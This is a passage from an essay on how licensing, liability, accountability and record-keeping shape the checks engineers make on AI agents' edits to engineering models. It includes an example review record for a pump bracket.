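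An employee without a licence might have found it harder to refuse an important client. The engineer could point to a rule that binds all licensed engineers, so the agency could not properly hire a more obliging one instead. NSPE's code also requires engineers to notify the authorities and withdraw if a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards.

This protection doesn't cover everyone who reviews agents' edits. Many American states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to be licensed, and scientists who run climate models have no seal to withhold. Employers would have to give these reviewers a similar right to stop a release.

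Liability also gives a reviewer little reason to check if nobody is likely to trace an error back to them. A reviewer who thinks only of their own interests gains from a check if

p × c × d × S > t,

where p is the probability of an error, c the catch rate and t the cost of the check, as before. The new terms are d, the probability that someone later traces a missed error to the reviewer, and S, what the reviewer would lose if that happened.

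Suppose 3 percent of edits are wrong, a half-hour check catches half of them, and the penalty is a six-month suspension, or about 1,000 hours of work. Let d be the chance that a reviewer who approves a wrong edit is penalized for it. The check is worth the reviewer's time only if d is more than 0.5/(0.03 × 0.5 × 1,000), or about 3.3 percent. Most engineers also care about the people who use their designs, so they will often check more than the penalty alone would justify.

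Silent errors may well fall below that threshold. Evans (2026) reports in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for North Carolina's licensing board, that 47 percent of the board's engineering cases came from the public. Members of the public can notice a cracked wall, but not that a factory model counts the same demand increase twice.

By this calculation, Elish's criticism is strongest when the screen doesn't show the error, because c is then zero and no penalty can make the check worthwhile. In that case, liability affects only who takes the blame. It can improve a review only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to find an error and act on it.

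### Whether accountability improves checking

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to test whether accountability makes people check better. They told some students to expect to justify their performance afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Students accountable for other things, such as speed, did not show this benefit. A firm that judges reviewers mainly by how many edits they approve per day may therefore hold them accountable without making them check better.

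The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more conscientious. Pilots also answer for their flights in their normal work, so the experiment may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

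How people have to account for a decision also affects how they think about it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to agree with it. If they have already decided when they learn that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend their decision.

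A manager who asks "Can we release this today?" shows the reviewer which answer they want. It would be better if a colleague with no stake in the schedule asked how the reviewer checked the supports, and if the reviewer knew in advance to expect such questions. A team should also ask about rejected edits, because a reviewer who answers only for missed errors can protect themselves by rejecting many correct edits.

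These experiments didn't involve engineers reviewing an agent's work. The participants also expected to explain themselves soon afterwards, whereas a bracket may fail years after someone approves it. Asking engineers often to explain their ordinary reviews may therefore improve checking more than the distant threat of losing a licence, but nobody has tested this on agents' edits.

### What to write down

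A colleague can ask useful questions only if the reviewer leaves a record, and some rules already require one. Under *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*, engineers must keep records showing that they regularly and effectively supervised their subordinates. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks for records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tools and validation procedures. According to Evans, engineers in the state must be able to prove that they were in responsible charge.

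*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, relays a statement by the national council of licensing boards that calls for independent checks and clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The statement is not law in Idaho.

*Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) is based on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, clients, insurers and lawyers. It comes from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an association of engineering firms. The report concludes that firms should be able to explain how they reviewed an AI's output and which assumptions they accepted or rejected. Participants generally didn't want to document every exchange with the AI, which seems sensible because a complete log records what the agent did but not whether anyone read the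 log.

The table shows what such a record could contain for the hot pump bracket, after the agent has changed its material and load.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Edit | The instruction, the old and new versions of the model, and the version of the agent |
| Sources | True load of 2,000 newtons from the pump's data sheet; two bolts from the assembly drawing |
| Estimate before seeing the results | The supports should carry 2,000 × 1.5 = 3,000 newtons |
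| Examined | Material values, load, supports, and what the agent changed after the first run crashed |
| Tested | The supports carry 4,500 newtons, so the model applies the safety factor twice |
| Automatic checks | The model ran and the forces balance; no check compared the load with the data sheet |
| Assumptions accepted | The bolts do not slip |
| Assumptions rejected | A whole face holds the bracket; thermal expansion stays at the value for steel |
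| Not examined | Element size around the bolt holes; vibration from the pump |
| Decision | Rejected until the load, supports and thermal expansion are correct |

Software can fill in the versions and the automatic checks, but the reviewer should write the rest. An entry such as "supports checked" would be of little use, because a colleague couldn't tell what the reviewer had compared the supports with. If an entry cites the data sheet for the 2,000 newtons, a colleague can open the sheet and check the figure.

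A list of what the reviewer did not examine stops others from assuming that the approval covers more than it does. It also protects the reviewer if the information was never available. In Case 20-2, the engineer needed data on the condition of the pipes. NSPE first writes that someone requested this data, then that nobody knows whether the engineer did. A dated note would have settled whether the engineer requested it.

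Reviewers under pressure could invent entries, so someone needs to audit the records. If a colleague audits one record in 20 at random, a reviewer who fakes 50 records has a 92 percent chance of having at least one selected (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A made-up test result may happen to be right, so the software should also save the output of each test.

A full record might add five or ten minutes to a review, so a line or two would be enough for a rough comparison of ideas.

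If the record covers only the reviewer's actions, the reviewer could still become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The manager who set up the review should sign a separate page, updated every few months, that states how many edits each reviewer receives, how long they have for each one, who can stop a release, and what share of seeded errors the reviewers caught in the last test.
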